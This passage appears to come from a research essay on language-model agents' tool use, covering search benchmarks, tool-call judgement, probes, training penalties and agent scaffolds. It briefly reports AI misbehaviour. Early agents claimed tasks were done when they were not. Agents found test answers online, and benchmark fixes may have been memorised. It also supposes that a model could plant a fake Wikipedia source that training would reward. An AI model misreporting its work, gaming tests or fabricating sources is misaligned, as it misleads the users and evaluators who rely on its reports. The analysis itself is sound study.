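A better search engine partly made up for a weaker model. It more than doubled GPT-4.1's score, but GPT-5 still did better with keyword search than GPT-4.1 did with the better engine. More reasoning also helped. With the better engine and the same documents, raising gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased its score from 13.4% to 34.6% and its searches from about 2 to 24 per question.

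Chen and colleagues then added a tool that opened whole documents, because the search results showed only the beginning of each one. GPT-4.1 opened 1.85 documents per question and gained 8.2 points, while Qwen3-32B opened 0.27 and gained 1.3. The stronger model benefited more from the same tool, as one would expect if tools help more when a model reasons better.

### Searching for what the model already suspects

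By 2026, high scores on BrowseComp required less searching than before. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, an open model, answered 44.5% of the questions at least once in four attempts without any tools. Agents that could search also relied on memory, guessing an answer and then looking for confirmation. More than half of their queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning instead of in a search result.

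Guessing first can be a sensible way to search. For the television drama, thinking of likely titles and checking their casts is quicker than looking up every actress who began work in 1993. This approach fails when the model has no good guess to start from.

*LiveBrowseComp* tests that case with 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before the test was made, such as newly disclosed software flaws. It leaves out major news events, which a model might have learned about in later training. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of those from BrowseComp, so the new ones were probably not harder to search for. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 overtaking GLM 5.1. DeepSeek fell from 51.4%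 to 37.6%, while GLM fell from 68.0% to 33.9%.

In *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), another test built around changing knowledge, web access also supplied facts that reasoning could not. Without tools, accuracy stayed at roughly 1–5% for models of very different sizes, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached only 9.0% on the English questions. A larger model cannot make up for a missing fact. With web tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2%, so it still did not answer more than half the questions correctly.

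### When search makes answers worse

Some models do worse with search than without it. In Zhou and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% from memory, but DeepSeek's chat product, which uses R1 with web search, scored 7.6%. The researchers suspect that unreliable pages displaced correct answers the model already had. The comparison is imperfect because they tested the product through its public interface and told the model without search to answer from its own knowledge instead of refusing. The product also searched only once per question, so a single bad set of results could mislead it.

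Repeated searching seems to help. On 50 medical questions in *MedBrowseComp* (2025), o3 answered 19 with ordinary search and 25.5 as a research agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 14 to 24.5. The benefit was greatest on questions that required four or five steps.

*LiveBrowseComp* tested the effect of bad search results in a more controlled way. The researchers removed all the supporting evidence from Chen and colleagues' collection, leaving irrelevant pages and pages that looked relevant but did not contain the answer. Six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions from memory, but only 6.2% when they searched this collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Some of the drop may be due to caution, since a model that finds no support for its guess has a good reason not to give it, and the score counts a missing answer as wrong. But agents also made poor use of good evidence. When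 a search did return a supporting document, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

A model with internet access can also repeat false claims from the pages it finds. When asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and cited an unreliable source. Nakano and colleagues chose this example to show a failure, and WebGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 overall. But they warned that citations make false answers look more authoritative. Their training could also encourage a model to pick sources that judges would find convincing, even if those sources did not represent the evidence fairly.

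A person who plants a false page can exploit the same weakness, and a model might even plant one itself. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward this if the model ever happened to do it. WebGPT could not do this directly because it could only send searches and follow existing links.

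### Finding the test's answers online

Search can also raise a model's test score without making it better at research, because many test questions are on public websites, often with their answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases on six medical tests. Most of their experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba whose searches and reasoning they could read in full.

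On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions online. MedQA uses American medical licensing questions. In 39 cases where the agent found a MedQA answer online, it had the right answer 8% of the time just before it found the page and 90% of the time one turn later. Some websites listed the answer options in a different order, which at first misled the agent.

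These leaks explain only part of the benefit of search. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. Excluding the questions whose answers it had found, its score with search would be about 85%, based on Wang and colleagues' figures. Most of the 15-point gain therefore remains, if the leaked questions were about as hard as the others and the researchers caught nearly all the leaks. The largest inflation they report is 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, although the agent found an explicit answer to only three of them.

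Finding many leaked answers online does not necessarily raise a model's score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The score without search left little room for improvement, so a weaker model could have gained far more from the same pages.

Blocking well-known websites does not fully prevent leakage. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the 100 MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues recommend testing agents on a closed collection of documents and publishing their full search records, so that others can see how the agents reached their answers.

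### When a written solution is enough

Internet access can substitute for a model's reasoning when another person has already worked out the solution and published it. For example, someone who uses a model to fix a common software error usually doesn't care whether it works out the fix or finds it on a forum, since the result is the same if the page is right and fits the problem. This applies to a good deal of ordinary work.

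A high score that depends on finding worked answers is poor evidence for forecasting how a model will do on problems that nobody has solved in public, such as original research or a company's unexplained fall in sales. BrowseComp questions fall between these cases. The facts are online, but usually no single page connects them, so the agent has to connect them itself.

Reasoning also matters when a published solution almost fits. Suppose a model looks up the standard dose of a drug for a patient whose kidneys clear it slowly. Even if the page is accurate and the model copies it correctly, the dose could be too high. To avoid the mistake, the model has to recognise that kidney function matters, then either search again or work out the adjustment itself.

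## Whether models know when to call a tool

Kannegieter doubts that tools can help models much, because he thinks models are bad at judging when to use them. A model's final score doesn't measure this judgment. A model that searches the web for every question may score well even if most of its searches added nothing, and one that already knows the answers may score just as well without searching. A proper test has to establish whether a tool would have helped on each question, then compare that with whether the model used one.

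### Need, utility and cost

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a framework for such a test in *To Call or Not to Call*. They put each question to a model under three conditions: without the tool, with an instruction to use it, and with freedom to choose. Scores run from 0 to 1. Let s₀(x) be the model's score on question x without the tool and s₁(x) its score with it.

A model needs the tool on a question if s₀(x) is below some acceptable level. The tool's utility is the change that it makes to the score:

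Δ(x) = s₁(x) − s₀(x).

If calls are free, a model should make every call with a positive Δ. If calls take money or time, it should make only those whose gain is worth the money or time. If it is limited to K calls, the best policy is to use them on the K questions with the largest gains.

Utility can't exceed need, if we measure need by how far the unaided score falls short of perfect. No score can be higher than 1, so

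Δ(x) ≤ 1 − s₀(x).

A model that scores 0.9 out of 1 unaided can gain at most 0.1 from any tool. A model that needs more help can still gain nothing if the search finds nothing useful or the model misreads the results. Utility is harder to judge in advance than need, because need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool will return and how the model will use it.

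Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. They used two tools, a calculator and a web search that returned up to five short results, with three tasks for each. The search tasks were 500 requests to describe something that people had mentioned to ChatGPT, 500 factual questions from ChatGPT users, and 314 short questions with definite answers. The calculator tasks were word problems with large numbers, products of up to eight numbers, and squares of numbers with up to 40 digits. GPT-4o split each description into separate claims and checked each one on the web, and the score was the share that were correct.

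On the descriptions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched for 32% of them and scored 0.85. Picking the better of its answers with and without search for each description, after seeing both scores, would have given 0.94. Search therefore helped with some descriptions and hurt with others, but GPT-5.5 gained nothing overall from being able to choose when to search.

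But no real policy could reach 0.94, because no model can see both scores before it decides whether to search. Some of the differences between the two answers are also luck, since GPT-5.5 can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that search were useless and every answer had an independent 85% chance of being right. Choosing the better of the two answers in hindsight would still score 1 − 0.15² ≈ 0.98, which is 13 points higher than always searching or never searching.

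### Better than chance, but not by much

A fairer comparison is with a model that searches equally often but picks the questions at random. If a model searches on a share r of the questions, random picking would give an expected score of

s₀ + r(s₁ − s₀),

where s₀ and s₁ are now averages over all the questions. The table applies this formula to some of Wu and colleagues' results.

| Model and task | Never searches | Always searches | Model decides (share searched) | Random choice, same share | Best in hindsight |
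| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, descriptions | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, descriptions | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5, descriptions | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, users' questions | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 (38%) | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5, users' questions | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5, short questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.61 | 0.76 |

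GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose fairly well when to search. On the descriptions, it got about three-quarters of the benefit of searching every time with less than a third of the searches. On the users' questions, its answers improved when it could choose whether to search but got worse when it searched every time. GPT-5.5 beat random choice by about five points on the short questions and hardly at all on the other two tasks.

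Differences of a point or two in tool-calling scores mean little. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that these scores can change substantially with the random seed, the wording of the system prompt and how the software passes earlier turns to the model. This can make rankings of models unreliable in conversations with several turns.

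Some of the other models seemed to follow a habit instead of judging each question. On the same 500 descriptions, a Mistral model never searched, the smallest Llama model always did, and Gemma 3 searched for 92% of them. In hindsight, each model should have searched for 51% to 59% of them.

Models' own statements about whether they needed help were also unreliable. Wu and colleagues asked each model separately whether it knew the answer or needed help, and small changes in the question's wording could change the reply. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it didn't.

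Models also managed budgets badly. When Wu and colleagues gave each search a price and told the models how many they could still afford, most searched less as the price rose but still overspent. When the models had to work out that number themselves, none controlled its spending. A developer can easily enforce a limit in software, but the software would still need a way to choose which questions to search for.

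The calculator results show that a model must be able to use a tool properly as well as recognise when it needs one. Llama 3.2 3B got 17% of the products right without the calculator and none with it. On the word problems, its score fell from 18% to 2%. It often failed to use the calculator properly, even on problems where it needed one. GPT-5.5 did not have this problem, and the calculator raised its score on squares of long numbers from 81% to 100%.

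### Unnecessary and harmful calls

Searching can make a good answer worse. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and all its claims were correct. The search results were mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. Using these results, the model wrote about football, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the 500 descriptions, and search moved 154 of those into a higher scoring band. Search also moved 48 of the other 150 into a lower band. Part of that harm may be chance, because an answer already in the top band can only move down.

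In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) looked for unnecessary tool calls in school maths problems. They classed a problem as simple for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools, and as complex otherwise. They then offered the model a Python interpreter and counted its calls.

| Model | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem | Score on complex problems, without and with Python |
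| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 11% → 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | 12% → 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 23% → 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 9% → 20% |

Gemini called Python almost as often on problems it could solve unaided as on those it could not, and Claude called it more often on the simple ones. GPT-5.2 did distinguish between the two kinds of problem, but it called Python so rarely that it probably missed many chances to improve its answers.

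Zeng and colleagues also report that access to Python made most models worse on simple problems, with Gemini's score falling from 98% to 86%. But some of the changes in both groups would have appeared even if Python had no effect, because the researchers sorted the problems by the models' scores without tools and then used those same scores as the baseline. Problems that a model had solved by luck would tend to land in the simple group, and its score on them would tend to fall on any second test. The call counts are therefore better evidence of poor judgement than the changes in score.

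A more detailed test measured how reliably Qwen3-8B could solve each problem unaided, using 1,024 attempts per problem. On problems it solved more than 90% of the time, it still made an average of 2.2 calls when Python was available. Yet both Qwen3-8B and Gemini often made no call on problems they almost never solved. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models wrongly believed they had already found the answer. This is the weakness critics mean when they say that models can't recognise what they don't know.

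Models also sometimes call irrelevant tools, which is even harder to justify. In another test, none of the available tools was relevant to the user's request, so the right response was to call none. Leading models did this 80.2% of the time on average, and open models 62.5%. Developers usually expect the tools they offer to be useful, and models may have learned from training to use whatever is available.

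### Calls whose results make no difference

A model can call a suitable tool and then ignore what it returns. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six open models that answer questions about images and can crop and enlarge part of an image. The researchers secretly replaced each enlarged crop with one from a different part of the image, which should have lowered a model's score if it was relying on its crops.

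On V\*, a test of finding small details in images, the model DeepEyes scored 83.3% with the right crops and 83.8% with the wrong ones, so it was cropping images without using the crops. Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, partly because it often noticed that the crop was wrong and asked for more, reaching its limit on calls in 85% of cases.

To measure the value of a single call, Wang and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers. Let g be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. They compared g after the real crop with g after a replacement crop, keeping everything before it the same:

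visual evidence gain = g(real crop) − g(replacement crop).

If a real crop raises g to 0.8 and a replacement crop raises it to 0.7, the gain is only 0.1, whatever g was before the call. Subtracting the replacement's result matters because cropping can itself make a model more confident. With DeepEyes, replacement crops raised g by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.41 for real crops.

The researchers used this measure to sort each model's attempts on V\* into four groups. An attempt counted as "calling without looking" if the model was almost certain of the right answer before its first call, or if none of its crops helped. It counted as "looking without planning" if at least one crop helped but the model kept calling after it was almost certain or until it reached the limit.

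| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Effective use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

The ability to crop images added 6.9 points to Qwen3-VL-8B's score on V\*, and nearly all of the gain came from the one-fifth of attempts in which it used crops effectively. This is partly true by definition, because an attempt counts as effective only if some crop moved the model toward the correct answer. More informatively, the model made a call that it didn't need or that didn't help in about seven attempts out of ten. Some of these calls might have been sensible checks on answers to which the model already gave a high probability, but a crop that has no effect on the answer can't correct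 a mistake.

### Is the judgement missing or unused?

These results could mean that models have no information about when they need a tool, or that they have it but don't act on it. Developers would have to teach the judgement from scratch in the first case, but in the second they might only have to get models to use the information they already have, as Aschenbrenner would expect.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tried to find out which is true. They built When2Tool, a set of 18 simulated environments that cover three reasons for needing a tool: a calculation may be too large, a fact may be missing from the model's memory, or a procedure may have too many steps to follow reliably. Each environment has three levels of difficulty. The easy tasks include naming the capital of France, while some of the hard ones are questions about invented people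 and events, which no model could answer from memory. Without tools, six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks and 16% of the hard ones.

By default, the models called tools too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. An instruction to call tools "only if necessary" made almost no difference. When the prompt described tools as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, calls fell by an average of 0.55 per easy task and 0.35 per hard task. The models skipped many necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones, and their accuracy on hard tasks fell by 11 points.

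Asking the Qwen models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting helped them avoid some unnecessary calls but lowered their accuracy on hard tasks. Given the same instruction, the two Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. The smaller one's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's hidden states whether it needs a tool. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a task and uses to produce its answer. The researchers recorded them at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They also ran each task without tools and counted the model as needing a tool if it failed. The probe, trained on 900 such examples, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into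 a probability that the model needs a tool.

They measured the probe's accuracy by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random task for which the model needs a tool than to a random task for which it doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. On new tasks, the probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models.

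Sun and colleagues used the probe to control the models' tool use. If the probability was low, their software started the model's reply with a statement that the model could solve the task directly. If the probability was high, the reply started with a statement that the model needed a tool. The model then wrote the rest. On average, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points.

Results for Qwen3-14B show how much more selective this was than a prompt.

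| Qwen3-14B on 2,250 tasks | Accuracy | Tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default prompt | 93.7% | 2,211 |
| Prompt to use tools sparingly | 77.3% | 1,020 |
| Probe | 92.4% | 1,227 |

The average loss was 1.7 points, but results varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2. On tasks that required a chain of three calls, Llama 3.3 70B had been using too few tools. The probe made it call tools 82% more often, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 80%.

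Sun and colleagues conclude that the models already know when they need tools but fail to act on it. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that a separate program, called a probe, can predict the need from a model's hidden states. The model itself may not be able to use that information. The probe also learned from 900 tasks on which researchers had already recorded the model's successes and failures, so its predictions depend partly on those records.

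The probe may partly be detecting features that make a task look hard, such as very long numbers. It did well within each difficulty level, so it wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones, but Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out subtler cues. When they applied a Qwen3-4B probe to six sets of ordinary factual questions without retraining, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. That is still well above chance, but real questions don't divide as neatly into those a model can and can't answer.

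The researchers also asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability of "No" in place of the probe. At about 0.76 calls per task, this method reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the probe. At least for this model, much of the information about when a tool was needed could be obtained by asking, but the model did not use it by default.

### Why utility is harder to predict

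Wu and colleagues trained similar estimators on their six open models, using small neural networks instead of Sun and colleagues' simple probe. One set predicted whether a model needed to search, and another predicted whether searching would improve its answer. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the six models.

| Task | Predicting need | Predicting utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions | 0.55–0.80 | 0.56–0.69 |
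| Users' questions | 0.54–0.67 | 0.53–0.67 |
| Short questions | 0.50–0.88 | 0.62–0.82 |

The need estimators did much worse than the probes in When2Tool, probably in part because real users' questions are less clear-cut than purpose-built tasks. Wu and colleagues also used only the last layer of each model, while Sun and colleagues used every layer. The utility estimators sometimes clearly beat chance, but they couldn't reliably pick out the questions on which search would help most. Giving them a description of the tool didn't consistently improve them.

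Estimating a model's need to search was often enough to improve decisions about whether to search. Using the need estimator for these decisions raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on descriptions from 0.72 to 0.76. This matched its score when it searched every time, with 28% fewer searches.

The need estimator failed where the model couldn't use the tool well. Mistral scored 0.52 on the word problems without a calculator and 0.28 when it had to use one. When it could choose, it called the calculator on 5% of problems and scored 0.51. The estimator made it use the calculator on 43% of them, and its score fell to 0.43. Mistral couldn't solve many of these problems unaided, but the calculator didn't help.

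This weakens the claim that models already contain the judgement they need. To decide well whether to call a tool, a model has to recognise what it lacks and predict what it will get from the tool. Hidden states seem to contain a good deal of information about what the model lacks, but much less about what it will get from the tool.

### What training does to the decision

Unnecessary calls can also come from the way developers train models. Zeng and colleagues express the decision as a comparison of benefits and costs. Let P₁ be the chance of a right answer with a call and P₀ the chance without one, R the reward for a right answer, C the extra cost of the call, and λ the weight that training gives to costs. The call is worthwhile if

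P₁ − P₀ > λC / R.

In the most common kind of reinforcement learning for tool use, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. λ is then zero, so a call is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success at all. Calling a tool on nearly every problem may therefore be the best policy, and a model that does so may still be able to tell easy problems from hard ones.

Zeng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in this way, and the number of rounds of tool calls per competition maths problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. They then continued training with a small penalty for tool calls. A wrong answer scored −1, and a right answer scored 1 minus 0.05 for each call. Under this scoring, a model that is right 90% of the time without a tool gains from a single call only if the call raises its accuracy above 92.3%.

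Across three sets of maths problems, the penalty reduced tool calls by 66.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.9 for the larger. But the smaller model lost about four points on one of the two sets of competition problems, so some of the calls it no longer made may have been useful.

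*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) argues that penalising every tool call can discourage a model from exploring on hard questions, where it needs tools most. Its method penalises a call only when the model could have answered without one. On models with seven billion parameters, the method reduced tool use by 20% on average compared with a standard training method and improved performance by about 10%.

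Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate from a model's own attempts where the model's knowledge is sufficient. The critic lets training reward or penalise each tool call separately instead of giving every call in a successful attempt the same credit. On questions that a 7-billion-parameter model could answer from memory, training with the critic reduced tool use by 53% and raised accuracy by 9.8 points compared with a standard training method. A 3-billion-parameter model improved more, which suggests that better decisions about tools can partly make up for a smaller model's more limited knowledge.

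A model that gets better at deciding when to call a tool can end up calling it more often. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the average number of calls per attempt from less than one to about one on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose at the same time.

How developers train the decision seems to matter a good deal. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on up to 6,000 examples in which it answered directly if it could and called a tool if it couldn't. Its accuracy improved slightly, but it called tools about as often as before, so imitating good decisions did not teach it when it needed a tool. The more successful methods rewarded or penalised the model for its own choices.

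These experiments mostly used open models with no more than 32 billion parameters. They show that training can improve a model's decisions about tools it has practised with, but not that the model will decide well about a tool it has never used.

### Learning what an unfamiliar tool does

Hallinan and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 could learn to use poorly described tools by trying them out. In their method, ToolObserver, a second copy of GPT-5 revises the tool descriptions after each attempt at a task, and the model uses the revised descriptions in the next attempt.

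The simplest tools were ordinary functions, such as one that gets the weather or one that calculates the area of a polygon. The researchers replaced their names with meaningless ones and removed the descriptions. After trying the functions, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks. In another version, it had the descriptions but no information about the inputs. At first it completed none of the tasks because it kept calling the functions without inputs. After using ToolObserver, it completed 86%, compared with 95% with the full documentation. It had no access to the right answers while learning and typically needed two or three rounds.

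Chess was harder. GPT-5 had four tools that suggested moves, each designed for a different stage of the game, and had to choose one every turn without knowing which tool was for which stage. The table compares its choices before learning, after learning, and with a full description of each tool.

| GPT-5's task | Before learning | After learning | With full documentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
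| Chess, best tool for the stage of the game | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess, strongest tool | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Web research, correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

With no information, GPT-5 chose the best tool for the stage of the game about as often as it would have by chance. After learning, it did much better, and its playing strength rose from a rating of 728 to 1,020, still far below the 1,411 it reached with full documentation. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, improved less, from 24.9% to 32.1%. Even with full documentation, it chose the best tool only 52.8% of the time.

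In the second chess test, the tools differed only in playing strength. GPT-5 always chose the strongest tool when the documentation identified it, but it learned little from the games about which tool was strongest. Choosing the strongest tool is a strict measure, since a weaker one may be good enough to beat a weak opponent, and GPT-5's rating did rise from 1,572 to 1,756. In the research test, GPT-5 had to learn which subjects each of several search engines covered, and trying them out barely helped.

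GPT-5 learned well when a mistake produced an immediate and clear result, such as an error message about a missing input. It learned slowly in the chess test, where the effect of a choice appeared many moves later, and in the research test, when a search returned something plausible but not useful. Much of the work that forecasters care about is more like these two tests. For example, if a company's database returns last year's prices without marking them as old, a model may not notice until long after using them, if at all.

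### The strong and weak versions of the premise

Models have had a lot of practice with web search, so their good choices about it don't refute the strong form of the critics' premise, that models only repeat patterns from training. GPT-5's success with nameless functions is better evidence against that premise. The functions did familiar things, and Hallinan and colleagues supplied the routine of trying a tool and revising its description, but GPT-5 had to work out from the results what each function did and what inputs it took. Its progress at chess is also evidence, because no training example could have shown it which of the four unlabelled tools was best in the endgame.

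The models that researchers have tested show some judgement about tools, but not enough for many jobs. When only irrelevant tools were available, leading models still called them about a fifth of the time. GPT-5.5 did no better than chance at choosing which descriptions to look up.

Some of these failures may not last. The probes and most of the training experiments used small open models, partly because outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of commercial ones. The results may apply less to frontier models, which could already act on their own signals that they need a tool, or have been trained to do so. GPT-5.5 was also limited to 512 tokens per reply and had to decide on a single search, so its results may understate what it can do with more room to think and the chance to search again.

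How much the weak form matters to a forecast depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. An unnecessary calculation takes a fraction of a second, so a developer can tolerate thousands of them, but a missed search can leave an invented court case in a legal brief. Training and probes have made it somewhat easier to recognise when a model needs help. Predicting whether an unfamiliar tool will help is still much harder, and an AI remote worker would have to do so whenever it encountered a new system.

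## Why agents failed in 2023 and worked later

In the spring of 2023, many people tried to turn GPT-4 into an agent by running it in a loop, but few got useful work out of it. By late 2026, agents could finish research tasks that take a person several hours, often in simpler loops. This history is a rough natural experiment because the loops changed much less than the models did. If the early agents mainly lacked good tools, a better scaffold should have made them useful without a new model, but if they mainly lacked judgement, newer models should succeed even in a very plain scaffold.

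### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT in March 2023. The user typed in a goal, such as comparing five brands of headphones and saving a report, and the program then repeated four steps:

1. It sent the model the goal, a list of available commands and a record of recent steps.
2. The model wrote down its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command.
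3. The program ran the command, which might search the web, open a page, save a file or run some Python.
4. It added the result to the record and started again.

A few days later, the investor Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI, which worked through a to-do list. One call to the model carried out the task at the top of the list, another proposed new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list. A database stored the results so that the program could retrieve those relevant to the current task. The first version had no web access, so the model could carry out a task only by writing about it.

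Both programs spread quickly and disappointed most of their users. The agents repeated searches they had already made, split simple goals into more and more subtasks, or reported that they had finished when they hadn't. Every pass through the loop cost money, so a user could pay for dozens of calls and get no useful result.

People offered several explanations for the failures. One was memory. GPT-4's standard context window held only about 8,000 tokens, so the program had to drop or summarise earlier steps. Another was the tools, which often returned long, messy text from web pages. Egg Syntax blamed the models' poor planning. Small errors also add up over a long job, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 mainly to reply to a person, who can correct a bad answer before the next step. A programmer working on the scaffold can reduce the problems with memory and tools, but planning and training depend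 on the company that makes the model.

### What METR got out of GPT-4

METR (2024), a research group that tests AI agents, tried both kinds of remedy on a single base model. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small website and answering science questions using the web. The researchers first ran successive versions of GPT-4 in a basic scaffold, a loop whose only tools were a command line and Python. They then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold. They left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model.

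| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Basic loop | 5% |
| As released in March 2023 | Basic loop | About 20% |
| June 2023 update | Basic loop | 30% |
| June 2023 update | More tools, better prompts and a choice among eight actions at each step | 38% |

Aschenbrenner's essay describes these experiments as a rise from 5% to 20% to nearly 40%, and the 20% figure comes from his account. He attributes the last part of the rise to better post-training, tools and scaffolds together. In METR's results, OpenAI's post-training produced about three-quarters of the whole gain, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR's own work on tools and prompts added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

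Even those 8 points did not come only from tools, because METR chose among the eight possible actions using a second copy of the model, which it had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

METR also ran the August 2023 release of AutoGPT, which did noticeably worse than the basic loop with the same model. So AutoGPT's scaffold contributed to its failures. But an agent with a much better scaffold and the best available version of GPT-4 still failed 62% of METR's tasks.

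The base model was the same throughout, so Aschenbrenner can fairly count the whole rise as unhobbling, but most of it came from changes that only OpenAI could make. The base model's 5% may also be too low, because METR spent only a day or two looking for good prompts. A better prompt would reduce the share of the gain due to post-training. METR's tools might also have helped more if the researchers could have trained the model fully instead of through OpenAI's limited fine-tuning service.

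### The same loop with newer models

The reverse experiment keeps the scaffold and changes the model. Researchers have usually run it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of the bug and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. To compare models fairly, SWE-bench's maintainers run them all in mini-SWE-agent, a command-line loop of about 100 lines that they don't tune for higher scores.

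The table combines those results, as reported in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), with tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. The August 2025 scores are from Vals AI's *SWE-bench* and the September 2026 score is from its *SWE-bench Verified*.

| Date | Scaffold | Model | Faults fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 27.2% |
| August 2025 | SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 47.4% |
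| August 2025 | SWE-agent | o3 | 49.8% |
| February 2026 | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
| September 2026 | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

When mini-SWE-agent came out in mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score with it, 65%. Most of the more elaborate agents scored about 70%. The elaborate scaffolds therefore added around 5 points, while a little over a year of new models added 32 points in mini-SWE-agent. In SWE-agent, an older scaffold with more tools, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 also added 20 points, although neither model was trained to think at length, as o3 was.

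The loop changed slightly between the first two versions of mini-SWE-agent. The first extracted commands from the model's text, while the second uses formal tool calls. SWE-bench's maintainers warn that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

A score of 97% is also suspiciously high for this test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark as flawed and cites an earlier estimate that 5–10% of its problems contain errors. The faults and their fixes are public, so models may have seen them in training. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, examined 166 public runs submitted up to September 2026 and found 27 faults that no run had fixed. If Vals AI used all 500 problems, Claude Opus 5 failed on 15, so it must have fixed at least 12 of those 27. Some of its score may come from memory instead of skill. The same doubt applies to the rise from 65% to 76.8%, but less strongly.

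### Plain and elaborate scaffolds on one model

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time (METR, 2026). It is not how long the agent itself can work, since agents are usually much faster than people. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

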